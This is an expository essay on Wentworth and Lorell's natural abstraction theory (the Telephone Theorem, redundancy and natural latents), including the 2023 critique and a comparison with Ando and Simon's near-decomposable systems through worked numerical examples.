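Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* summarises the theorem as saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost over enough layers. This is too simple, because a quantity can carry information to the limit without ever passing exactly from one layer to the next. In Wentworth's own example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to the length of an original, with an independent error of about 1 millimetre in each, and throws the original away. They then copy each new piece twice in the same way, and repeat this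 every generation. No piece ever exactly matches its parent, and the averages of successive generations never exactly match either. But the average changes less and less as the number of pieces doubles, and its total error never grows beyond about 1 millimetre, so someone could still estimate the original length that well after a thousand generations.

### Is the theorem a tautology?

One reader called the mathematics of the theorem close to a tautology. It states the standard facts that information available only through an intermediary cannot increase, and that a quantity that never falls below zero cannot keep falling by a fixed amount. Its "deterministic constraint" is just the best estimate of the start, which stops changing once no more information is lost.

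This is largely right. The theorem also places no limit on the size of the summary. If a row of perfect copying machines passed on a whole library, every page would survive and the theorem would still hold. Parents passing on their DNA come close to this case. Wentworth accepts that some natural summaries are too large for a person to keep in mind, such as the DNA that similar trees share.

He defends the theorem as a guide to where researchers should look. It is usually impractical to calculate directly what one part of a large system reveals about a distant part, but much easier to search for quantities that neighbouring layers share. He also points out that claiming that a set of variables is a Markov blanket requires evidence, because the claim rules out every other channel between the two sides. In the children's game, for example, the players do not form such a chain if the last one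 can ask the first to repeat the message. The blankets would then have to include the first player's memory.

The theorem is therefore useful as a method, but it is not evidence that the world has simple summaries. That depends on the physical fact that noise and chaos destroy all but a few details.

### One summary for every direction

The telephone argument gives a separate summary for each way of nesting the blankets. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* looks for a single summary that works for all of them. It proposes that good summaries are *redundant*, meaning that we can read them off many different parts of a system. We can estimate how fast a gear turns from any small patch of it, but we can't tell how one particular atom is vibrating from a patch elsewhere on the gear.

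Wentworth imagines finding the redundant information through a procedure called resampling. We pick one part of the system, forget its state, and draw a new state at random from those that are plausible given all the other parts. Then we do the same with another part, and so on. If we forget the motion of one patch of the gear, the other patches still show the gear's speed, so the new state will match it. After many rounds, the vibrations are unrelated to the original ones, but the speed is the same.

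The surviving information must include everything that passes through a long series of blankets. We can compute it from each layer separately, so when we redraw part of one layer, another layer still contains it. Distant parts of the gear are independent given the surviving information.

This works only approximately for finite systems. Suppose we measure a stick repeatedly, with an independent error of about 1 millimetre each time. One round of resampling redraws our estimate of the length from the measurements, then redraws the measurements from the new estimate. After 100 rounds, the estimate has drifted by about 1.4 millimetres with 100 measurements, but only about 0.14 millimetres with 10,000. Given enough rounds, it drifts any distance. Wentworth considered infinitely many variables and infinitely many rounds, and left mathematicians to work out which limit to take first.

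### Natural latents

In December 2023, *Natural Latents*, an online article with the same short title as the later paper, introduced a version that allows for approximation from the start. A *latent* is a variable in someone's model that they do not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

$$X_1 \text{ and } X_2 \text{ are independent given } \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

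The condition on the left is *mediation*, which means Λ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. The condition on the right is *redundancy*, which means we can work out Λ from either part alone.

Suppose the parts are two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium, each with very many molecules. We can estimate the temperature precisely from either chunk alone. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of the other, because chaotic collisions have destroyed any other connection between them. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

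A variable can easily meet one condition without the other. The complete state of the first chunk is a mediator, since someone who knows it can learn nothing more about that chunk from the second, but nobody could recover it from the second chunk. A constant, such as the number 7, is recoverable from either chunk, but knowing it does not reduce what someone can learn about one chunk from the other.

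Some pairs have no natural latent. Suppose two parcels always have the same colour, and each has a random digit on its label. The colour is an exact natural latent. Now suppose the digits also agree 60 percent of the time. The colour now leaves out about 1.1 bits of the information the parcels share. Adding the digit to the latent doesn't help, because neither parcel determines the other's digit. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and the parts are otherwise independent.

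Wentworth and Lorell also mention Markov chains in which one component of the state stays almost constant for a long time while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. The slow component is approximately a natural latent between the starting state and a much later one, which makes the argument similar to Simon and Ando's.

### When one mind's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper asks when one mind can be sure that another's model contains its concepts. Alice and Bob each have a model of $X_1$ and $X_2$, with latents $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$. The theorem assumes three kinds of agreement:

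- They divide this piece of the world into the same two parts.
- They give the same probabilities for what they will observe in those parts.
- Each one's latent accounts for everything that the two parts have in common.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know the value of Bob's latent. By the third assumption, the two parts are then independent. But Alice's latent can be worked out from either part, with the same result. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

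For the other direction, Bob can use the complete state of $X_1$ as his latent, because it is a mediator. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, her latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The result survives small errors. If $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about a quantity, in bits, then

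$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2).$$

The terms on the right measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation and how far Alice's falls short of redundancy in each part.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the first term is zero. The first batch determines its own majority exactly. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly because the bias might be close to one half. Under the bound, someone who knows the bias therefore has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority on average. The true figure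 is about 0.041, so the bound is quite tight.

The error grows with the number of parts, so the result is much looser when there are many. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate parts.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob will use the same latents. Bob might track every molecule in a gas and never think about temperature. Alice's temperature is still a function of what he knows, but nothing guarantees that she can express his latent in terms of hers. Each latent determines the other only if both are natural. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to settle on natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest one that accounts for everything the parts share. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

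The theorem also assumes much of what a sceptic would question. Two minds with different senses may not divide the world into the same parts, and two minds with different experience may not make the same predictions. The theorem shows that if the minds already agree on the parts and the predictions, their hidden variables cannot differ in arbitrary ways. This is still a real result, because two models can make identical predictions with very different internal variables.

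### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique of Wentworth's work up to then. They had written out a full proof of the Telephone Theorem, so they accepted that the theorem was correct, but they thought readers took it to show much more than it did.

Their clearest example was abstractability. After the work on redundant information, Wentworth had written that this claim was "basically proven", while noting that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that the summary's low dimension was the whole claim. Wentworth agreed. He had assumed from his experience with physics that few quantities pass on unchanged, and he now thought this might not be true in general. He had also hoped to prove that the information available far away always follows one convenient family of probability distributions,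 which includes the bell curve, but that proof turned out to be wrong too.

They also objected to limits at infinity. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise hides it, along with everything else about the gear. Most useful concepts apply over some finite range, and a theorem about infinite distance does not identify them. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted finite distances had been harder to handle than he expected.

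Another objection was that the summaries depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both near the left wall of a box or both near the right. Each particle's position reveals roughly where the other is, so the two positions contain redundant information. But a physicist may describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. If these two numbers are independent, the redundancy is gone. Wentworth answered that physics is local, so we should divide the world into patches of space and time rather than combinations of distant things. Jenner was not convinced, because midpoints and distances are reasonable variables.

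Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that information theory does not account for how hard information is to use. Suppose Alice's latent is the smaller of two very large prime numbers and Bob's is their product. The product determines the smaller prime, so a translation exists, but Bob may be unable to compute the prime in a reasonable time. If an AI system's concepts contained ours only in this sense, engineers could do little with them. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap.

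Finally, they were worried that Wentworth had published no major experiment almost two years after announcing a project to test the hypothesis. He had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, but this basically failed. A more limited attempt with a network that generates images went well, but he had not written up either one. Evidence from other researchers was mixed. Networks often learn similar representations of images, but in one study of a mathematical task, they learned different representations even when they had the same design and were given the same data in the same order.

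### What later work answers

Natural latents answer the objection about infinity because their conditions apply to two parts at any distance and include explicit error terms. The 2025 paper also contains complete proofs, whereas the work on redundancy had only proof sketches.

The other objections remain. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob choose the same variables, and they do not consider how hard the translation is to compute. They do not show that natural latents exist in most physical systems, or that these latents are small. As evidence that minds converge, they mention that people understand each other, that researchers find recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and that engineers can often merge parts of different networks. This evidence fits the hypothesis but does not show that the shared concepts meet the two conditions. The theory also does not cover learning.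 A mind may fail to find a natural latent because it has too little data or computing power. If even the smallest adequate summary is too large for it, what it leaves out may depend on its goals. The theory's assumption about what agents need in order to act also remains open.

The main result from 2026 concerns the link between theory and data. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker form of redundancy, which they call *stochastic*. It requires only that once one part is known, the other adds no information about the latent. The stronger, *deterministic* form requires each part to determine the latent. They explain in the introduction to *Natural Latents* that the stochastic form gave less satisfying guarantees, and that they switched after proving that a stochastic latent exists only where a deterministic one does too.

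A step in that proof then turned out to be invalid, and they could not repair it. They published a new proof on 11 August 2026. The translation theorem did not depend on either proof, because it assumes the deterministic version. But the implication from stochastic to deterministic latents matters for experiments because, as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains, stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in a dataset. The researcher searches for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent, and can then compute the quantity they share.

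Such a search could show how common natural latents are outside textbook examples and whether people have words for them. Few researchers are available to carry it out. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time people.

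## The two arguments compared on the same systems

A limited search found no evidence that Simon influenced Wentworth, and no place where Wentworth or his commentators cite Simon. None of the five references in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper is by Simon. Three are on neural networks, one is on causality, and one is a 1975 article by the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine on theories that make the same predictions but describe the world differently. In their 2023 critique, *Natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner survey related research in machine learning, neuroscience, psychology and philosophy without mentioning Simon, and criticize Wentworth for engaging too little with existing work.

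Some of Simon's ideas may have reached Wentworth indirectly. A team Wentworth mentored reviewed research on how evolution produces modules, a field that goes back partly to Simon. The team also tried to reproduce the modular networks that Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 and tentatively concluded that the result does not replicate.

Simon's ideas therefore closely anticipate Wentworth's, but he is a precursor only in content. Simon wrote that we can study how two nations interact without following every citizen's dealings with every foreigner. Chan, Lang and Jenner explain Wentworth's idea with a mouse that runs from a cat without tracking each of the cat's hairs. Elsasser, whom Simon was answering, had put his claim about the cell in terms of information. Simon also called a structure redundant if some aspects of it can be inferred from others. He saw redundancy as a way to shorten a description,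 as in his square of repeated letters, whereas in Wentworth's account it lets people who look at different parts of a system arrive at the same summary.

### How much of one room's detail reaches the other

Wentworth asks what information about a system matters far away. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, a short definition on the forum where he publishes, allows "far away" to have various senses. In the four-cubicle building, let it mean the other side of the dividing wall, 50 minutes later. With a coupling of 0.01, the second room's mean is then

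$$m_2(50) = 0.0972\,x_1 + 0.0988\,x_2 + 0.4012\,x_3 + 0.4028\,x_4,$$

where $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the starting temperatures. Cubicle 2 counts slightly more than cubicle 1 because it is next to the wall. Heat that starts in cubicle 1 takes about a minute on average to get there, so its effect on the second room is always about a minute behind.

We can split the first room's contribution into a part that depends on the sum of its two temperatures and a part that depends on their difference:

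$$0.0972\,x_1 + 0.0988\,x_2 = 0.0980\,(x_1 + x_2) + 0.00076\,(x_2 - x_1).$$

If the two temperatures are independent and vary equally, the sum and the difference also vary equally. Each one's share of the first room's effect is then proportional to the square of its weight, so the sum accounts for all but about 0.006 percent. The sum also gives the room's mean, so the summary that Ando and Simon use to predict the building's future is also a very good answer to Wentworth's question.

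The sum is less accurate if we look sooner or make the wall thinner. After ten minutes, it leaves out 0.23 percent of the effect, because a one-minute head start matters more this early. With a coupling of 1, the difference between the rooms shrinks as much in 51 seconds as it did in 50 minutes with the thicker wall, and at that point the sum leaves out 15 percent of the effect.

A small effect can still carry a lot of information if measured precisely enough. Suppose the first room's starting temperatures each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and we already know the second room's. The part of the effect that the sum leaves out is then typically 0.005 degrees. The next table shows how much measuring the second room's mean after 50 minutes tells us about the first room's two starting temperatures.

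| Typical measurement error | Information about the first room | Part that the sum leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 degrees | 2.8 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 0.01 degrees | 6.1 bits | 0.18 bits |
| 0.001 degrees | 9.4 bits | 2.5 bits |

With exact readings of all four cubicles, we could run the equations backwards and recover the starting temperatures. After 50 minutes, unevenness inside the rooms that began at one degree has shrunk to about $10^{-44}$ degrees, but it is still there in the equations. In a real building, the random motion of the air molecules would hide it long before then.

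Ando and Simon therefore show that detail becomes small, while Wentworth needs it to become unreadable. Noise or limited precision makes small details unreadable, so someone who knows the decay rates and the size of the noise can work out when a given detail will disappear. Ando and Simon's kind of analysis provides the decay rates, which Wentworth's theorems don't.

### One thermometer per room

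Simon's single thermometer per room corresponds to Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition, because it doesn't matter which cubicle of a settled room the thermometer hangs in.

This is possible because temperatures within a room even out quickly. If the cubicles start at independent temperatures with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a reading from one of them typically differs from the room's mean by 3.5 degrees at first. The difference falls to about half a degree after one minute and to one or two hundredths of a degree after three.

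The same test can be used to find the rooms without a floor plan. If every cubicle has a thermometer with a typical error of 0.1 degrees, the readings in cubicles 1 and 2 share about 4.6 bits of information after three minutes, while those in cubicles 1 and 3 share less than a thousandth of a bit. After ten hours, every pair shares about 4 bits, because the whole building now has one temperature. If boxes slow the exchange between cubicles 1 and 2 to a rate of 0.01, their readings share less than a hundredth of a bit after three minutes, and the room has no common temperature to recover.

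The translation theorem also applies to a settled room. Suppose Alice describes the room by its temperature in whole degrees. She has to round because a noisy reading cannot determine the exact temperature. A single reading with an error of 0.1 degrees leaves an average of 0.26 bits of uncertainty about her number, mostly when the temperature is close to halfway between two whole degrees. If Bob's description of the room satisfies the theorem's assumptions about shared predictions and mediation, it leaves at most 0.52 bits of uncertainty about Alice's number, out of almost 4 bits. With thermometers ten times as accurate, the limit is about 0.05 bits.

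Both readings also show roughly where the temperature lies within a degree, but rounding removes this information from Alice's number. Her number therefore no longer accounts for everything the readings share, so Bob has no guarantee that he can express his own variables in terms of hers.

Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists can use the theorem to check whether their concepts will survive a change of theory. Physicists, for example, once explained heat as a fluid and later as the motion of molecules. Any new theory that predicts the two thermometers' readings as well as the old one, and explains everything the readings have in common, must still determine the room's temperature. Ando and Simon's theorem does not cover changes of theory, because it concerns one system and one set of equations.

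### The same window of time

For Markov chains, the two arguments match even more closely. Wentworth and Lorell treat the slow component of a chain as a natural latent between the first state and the state $T$ steps later. In a nearly decomposable chain, that component is the block that contains the current state.

If the four-state chain from Courtois's procedure starts in its long-run distribution, the uncertainty about the starting block is 0.88 bits before anyone observes the chain. The block can fail as a natural latent in two ways. It may leave out something that the first and later states have in common, or the later state may not reveal which block the chain started in.

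| Chain | Steps | Shared information that the block leaves out | Uncertainty about the starting block, given the later state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Original | 5 | 0.002 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Original | 100 | almost 0 | 0.84 bits |
| With the slow first block | 5 | 0.49 bits | 0.10 bits |

With more steps, the chain's current state depends less on where in the block it started, so the first error shrinks. But the chain also has more time to change blocks, so the second error grows. A block is therefore a good natural latent only when $T$ falls within the period of short-run equilibrium. In the chain with the slow first block, the first error is still about half a bit after five steps, because the chain is usually still in its starting state.

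Wentworth's resampling procedure is itself a Markov chain. Chan, Lang and Jenner identify it as essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard method in statistics, and note that redundant information corresponds, at least informally, to slow mixing. Statisticians usually want the chain to mix quickly, whereas Wentworth looks for whatever slows the mixing.

Suppose that two parcels are each red or blue, that their colours agree 99 percent of the time, and that each has a random digit on its label. In every round, we redraw the first parcel given the second, and then the second given the first. Each round replaces both digits with new random ones, but the second parcel's colour changes in only about 2 percent of rounds. If we group the possible states by that colour, the chain is nearly decomposable, and colour is its slow variable. So in this example, Ando and Simon's method would keep exactly the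 redundant information. However, the groups consist of possible states of the parcels, not of parts that interact weakly, and the parcels needn't interact at all.

### Locality without weak links

The uniform rod of 100 cells has no weak links, but heat can move only between neighboring cells. Suppose the ten cells of the first block start at independent temperatures with equal variance. We can then ask, as we did for the building, how well the block's mean temperature accounts for its effect on another block.

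| Block that we measure | Time | Effect of the first block that its mean leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 10 minutes | 39% |
| Second | 1,000 minutes | 0.004% |
| Tenth | 1,000 minutes | 0.08% |

After ten minutes, the heat that has reached the second block comes mainly from the cells near the border, so the mean is a poor summary. Almost no heat has reached the tenth block by then, so there is nothing to summarize. After 1,000 minutes, the mean is an almost perfect summary for the second block and nearly as good for the tenth.

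Distance therefore works mainly by delaying the heat. By the time the heat has crossed the rod, it has also spread within the first block, so where it started hardly matters. The thick wall in the building also delays the heat by letting it through slowly, so in both systems the detail disappears before the effect becomes large.

The rod shows that locality can produce good summaries without nearly decomposable groups, although the borders between its blocks remain arbitrary.

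### Weak links without closeness

Simon's telephone wires suggest the opposite case. Suppose two firms each have a branch in Tokyo and one in London. Each firm's branches communicate by cable and move their prices towards each other at a rate of 1 per minute. The two London branches are next door, but respond to each other's prices at a rate of only 0.01 per minute. If we list the branches in the order Tokyo, London, London, Tokyo, their prices follow the same equations as the temperatures of the four cubicles.

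The firms are the weakly linked groups, although each is spread over two continents. If the prices start at 30, 18, 10 and 14, the first firm charges about 24 in both cities after three minutes, and the second about 12. Someone who assumed that nearby things belong together and kept one average price per city would at that point get about 18 for both London and Tokyo, and would miss the difference between the firms.

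A defender of locality can reply, as with the telephone call, that the signal passes through every stretch of the cable. One reader raised a similar puzzle about starlight, which seems to reach the eye in a single step. Wentworth answered that the light crosses many layers of space and keeps its information almost perfectly through each one. These replies preserve locality as a physical premise. But the cable, like the row of perfect copying machines, passes on every digit of a price, so locality alone does not make the summary small.

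We can also remove the layers altogether by letting every cubicle in the building exchange heat directly with every other, at rate 1 within a room and 0.005 between rooms. No cubicle then shields another, so none has successive layers of cubicles around it. But the rooms are still nearly decomposable, with a spectral gap of about 100. The Telephone Theorem also applies if we use successive moments as the layers, because the present state separates the past from the future. This separation holds in any system whose next state depends only on its present one, even if its parts have no position in space.

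The two arguments can divide the same gas very differently. Simon treats a thin gas as a system of molecules, because the bonds inside a molecule are much stronger than the forces between molecules. Describing each molecule only by its position and speed leaves out its internal vibrations, but a litre of air still requires more than $10^{22}$ of these descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell divide the gas into chunks that have no walls between them and exchange energy freely, yet in equilibrium one temperature is enough to summarize them all.

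### Premises and conclusions

| | Ando and Simon | Wentworth and Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a system by | equations for how its parts change | probabilities for the states of its parts |
| Main premise | groups settle quickly and have weak links between them | mediation and redundancy; locality, noise and chaos are the reasons to expect them |
| What the user must supply | the parts and their groups | two or more parts, but no groups |
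| Kind of system | linear, with later extensions to some nonlinear ones | any system with a probability distribution |
| Accuracy | a limit for weak coupling; Courtois later estimated the error | a limit in the Telephone Theorem; finite errors for natural latents |
| Size of the summary | one number per group | no limit |
| Conclusion | the summaries predict the system's slow behaviour | other adequate models of the same parts determine the summary |
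| Main gap | does not show how common such systems are | does not show how common or how small natural latents are |

Both theories need a list of parts to begin with. Wentworth's criterion then requires less, since pairs of thermometers were enough to identify the rooms without anyone marking the walls. But each of those thermometers measured a single cubicle. If each instrument instead measured a combination of distant cubicles, as in the earlier example of the second observer, the same test could pick out different groups.

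His criterion also applies where Ando and Simon's proof fails, because it needs neither linear equations nor weakly linked groups. In the version of the tank that follows van der Pol's equation, the pump has two stable speeds at the same water level. Two observations of the pump a moment apart both show whether it is adding or removing water, so a natural latent between them has to include this as well as the level. We still need the equations to predict how long the pump will stay near that speed.

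Wentworth and Lorell also prove that a natural latent contains every quantity that can be recovered from each part separately. They expect systems that must cope with unreliable inputs to learn to track such quantities, but they don't prove this. For example, a heating controller that has to keep working when either of two thermometers fails can rely only on what both of them show. The need to cope with unreliable inputs would give different minds or machines a reason to use the same summaries. The 1961 theorem offers no equivalent reason.

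Chan, Lang and Jenner asked whether, in Wentworth's theory, summaries at finite distances form distinct levels or change gradually from one to the next. Simon's approach helps with this question. The answer depends on the spectral gap, which is wide in the building and narrow in the rod, so only the building has distinct levels.

They also ask why minds should track a gear's speed and temperature separately instead of some mixture of the two, since both are redundant. Wentworth's theorems don't rule out the mixture, but rates give a reason to avoid it. Suppose that without power the gear stops within a minute but takes 20 minutes to cool. A fast cold gear and a slow hot one may have the same value of the mixture now but quite different values a minute later, so the mixture's current value can't be used to predict its later one. For the building, the same reasoning awkwardly favours the overall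 mean and the difference between the rooms over the two room temperatures.

Simon also tried to explain why weakly linked groups exist. He argued that complex systems form from stable subassemblies, and that parts use up their strong bonds within a group, leaving only weak ones to link it to other groups. His explanation has gaps, but biologists and chemists can check its claims about how systems form. Wentworth's appeal to locality, noise and chaos explains why detail gets lost, but not why a world should contain gears, cells or firms.

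A physicist who had read the 2023 critique but only browsed Wentworth's posts thought the posts overlooked the most useful feature of quantities such as energy and momentum, which is that they can often be predicted from their own current values. Jenner replied that, as far as he understood, Wentworth was deliberately studying something else. The objection still matters for anyone who wants to use a natural latent to make forecasts. Being recoverable from many parts makes a quantity easy to measure and agree on, but doesn't ensure that it can be predicted from its current value.

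One proposal combines the two concerns. It defines a system's large-scale states by the most detailed division that both fits what observers can measure and follows a Markov process. The two averages that stayed at 18 degrees show why the division has to be the most detailed one. An observer can predict their future values almost perfectly from their current ones, but they leave out the slowly changing temperature difference between the rooms, which any observer with a thermometer in each room could also measure and predict.
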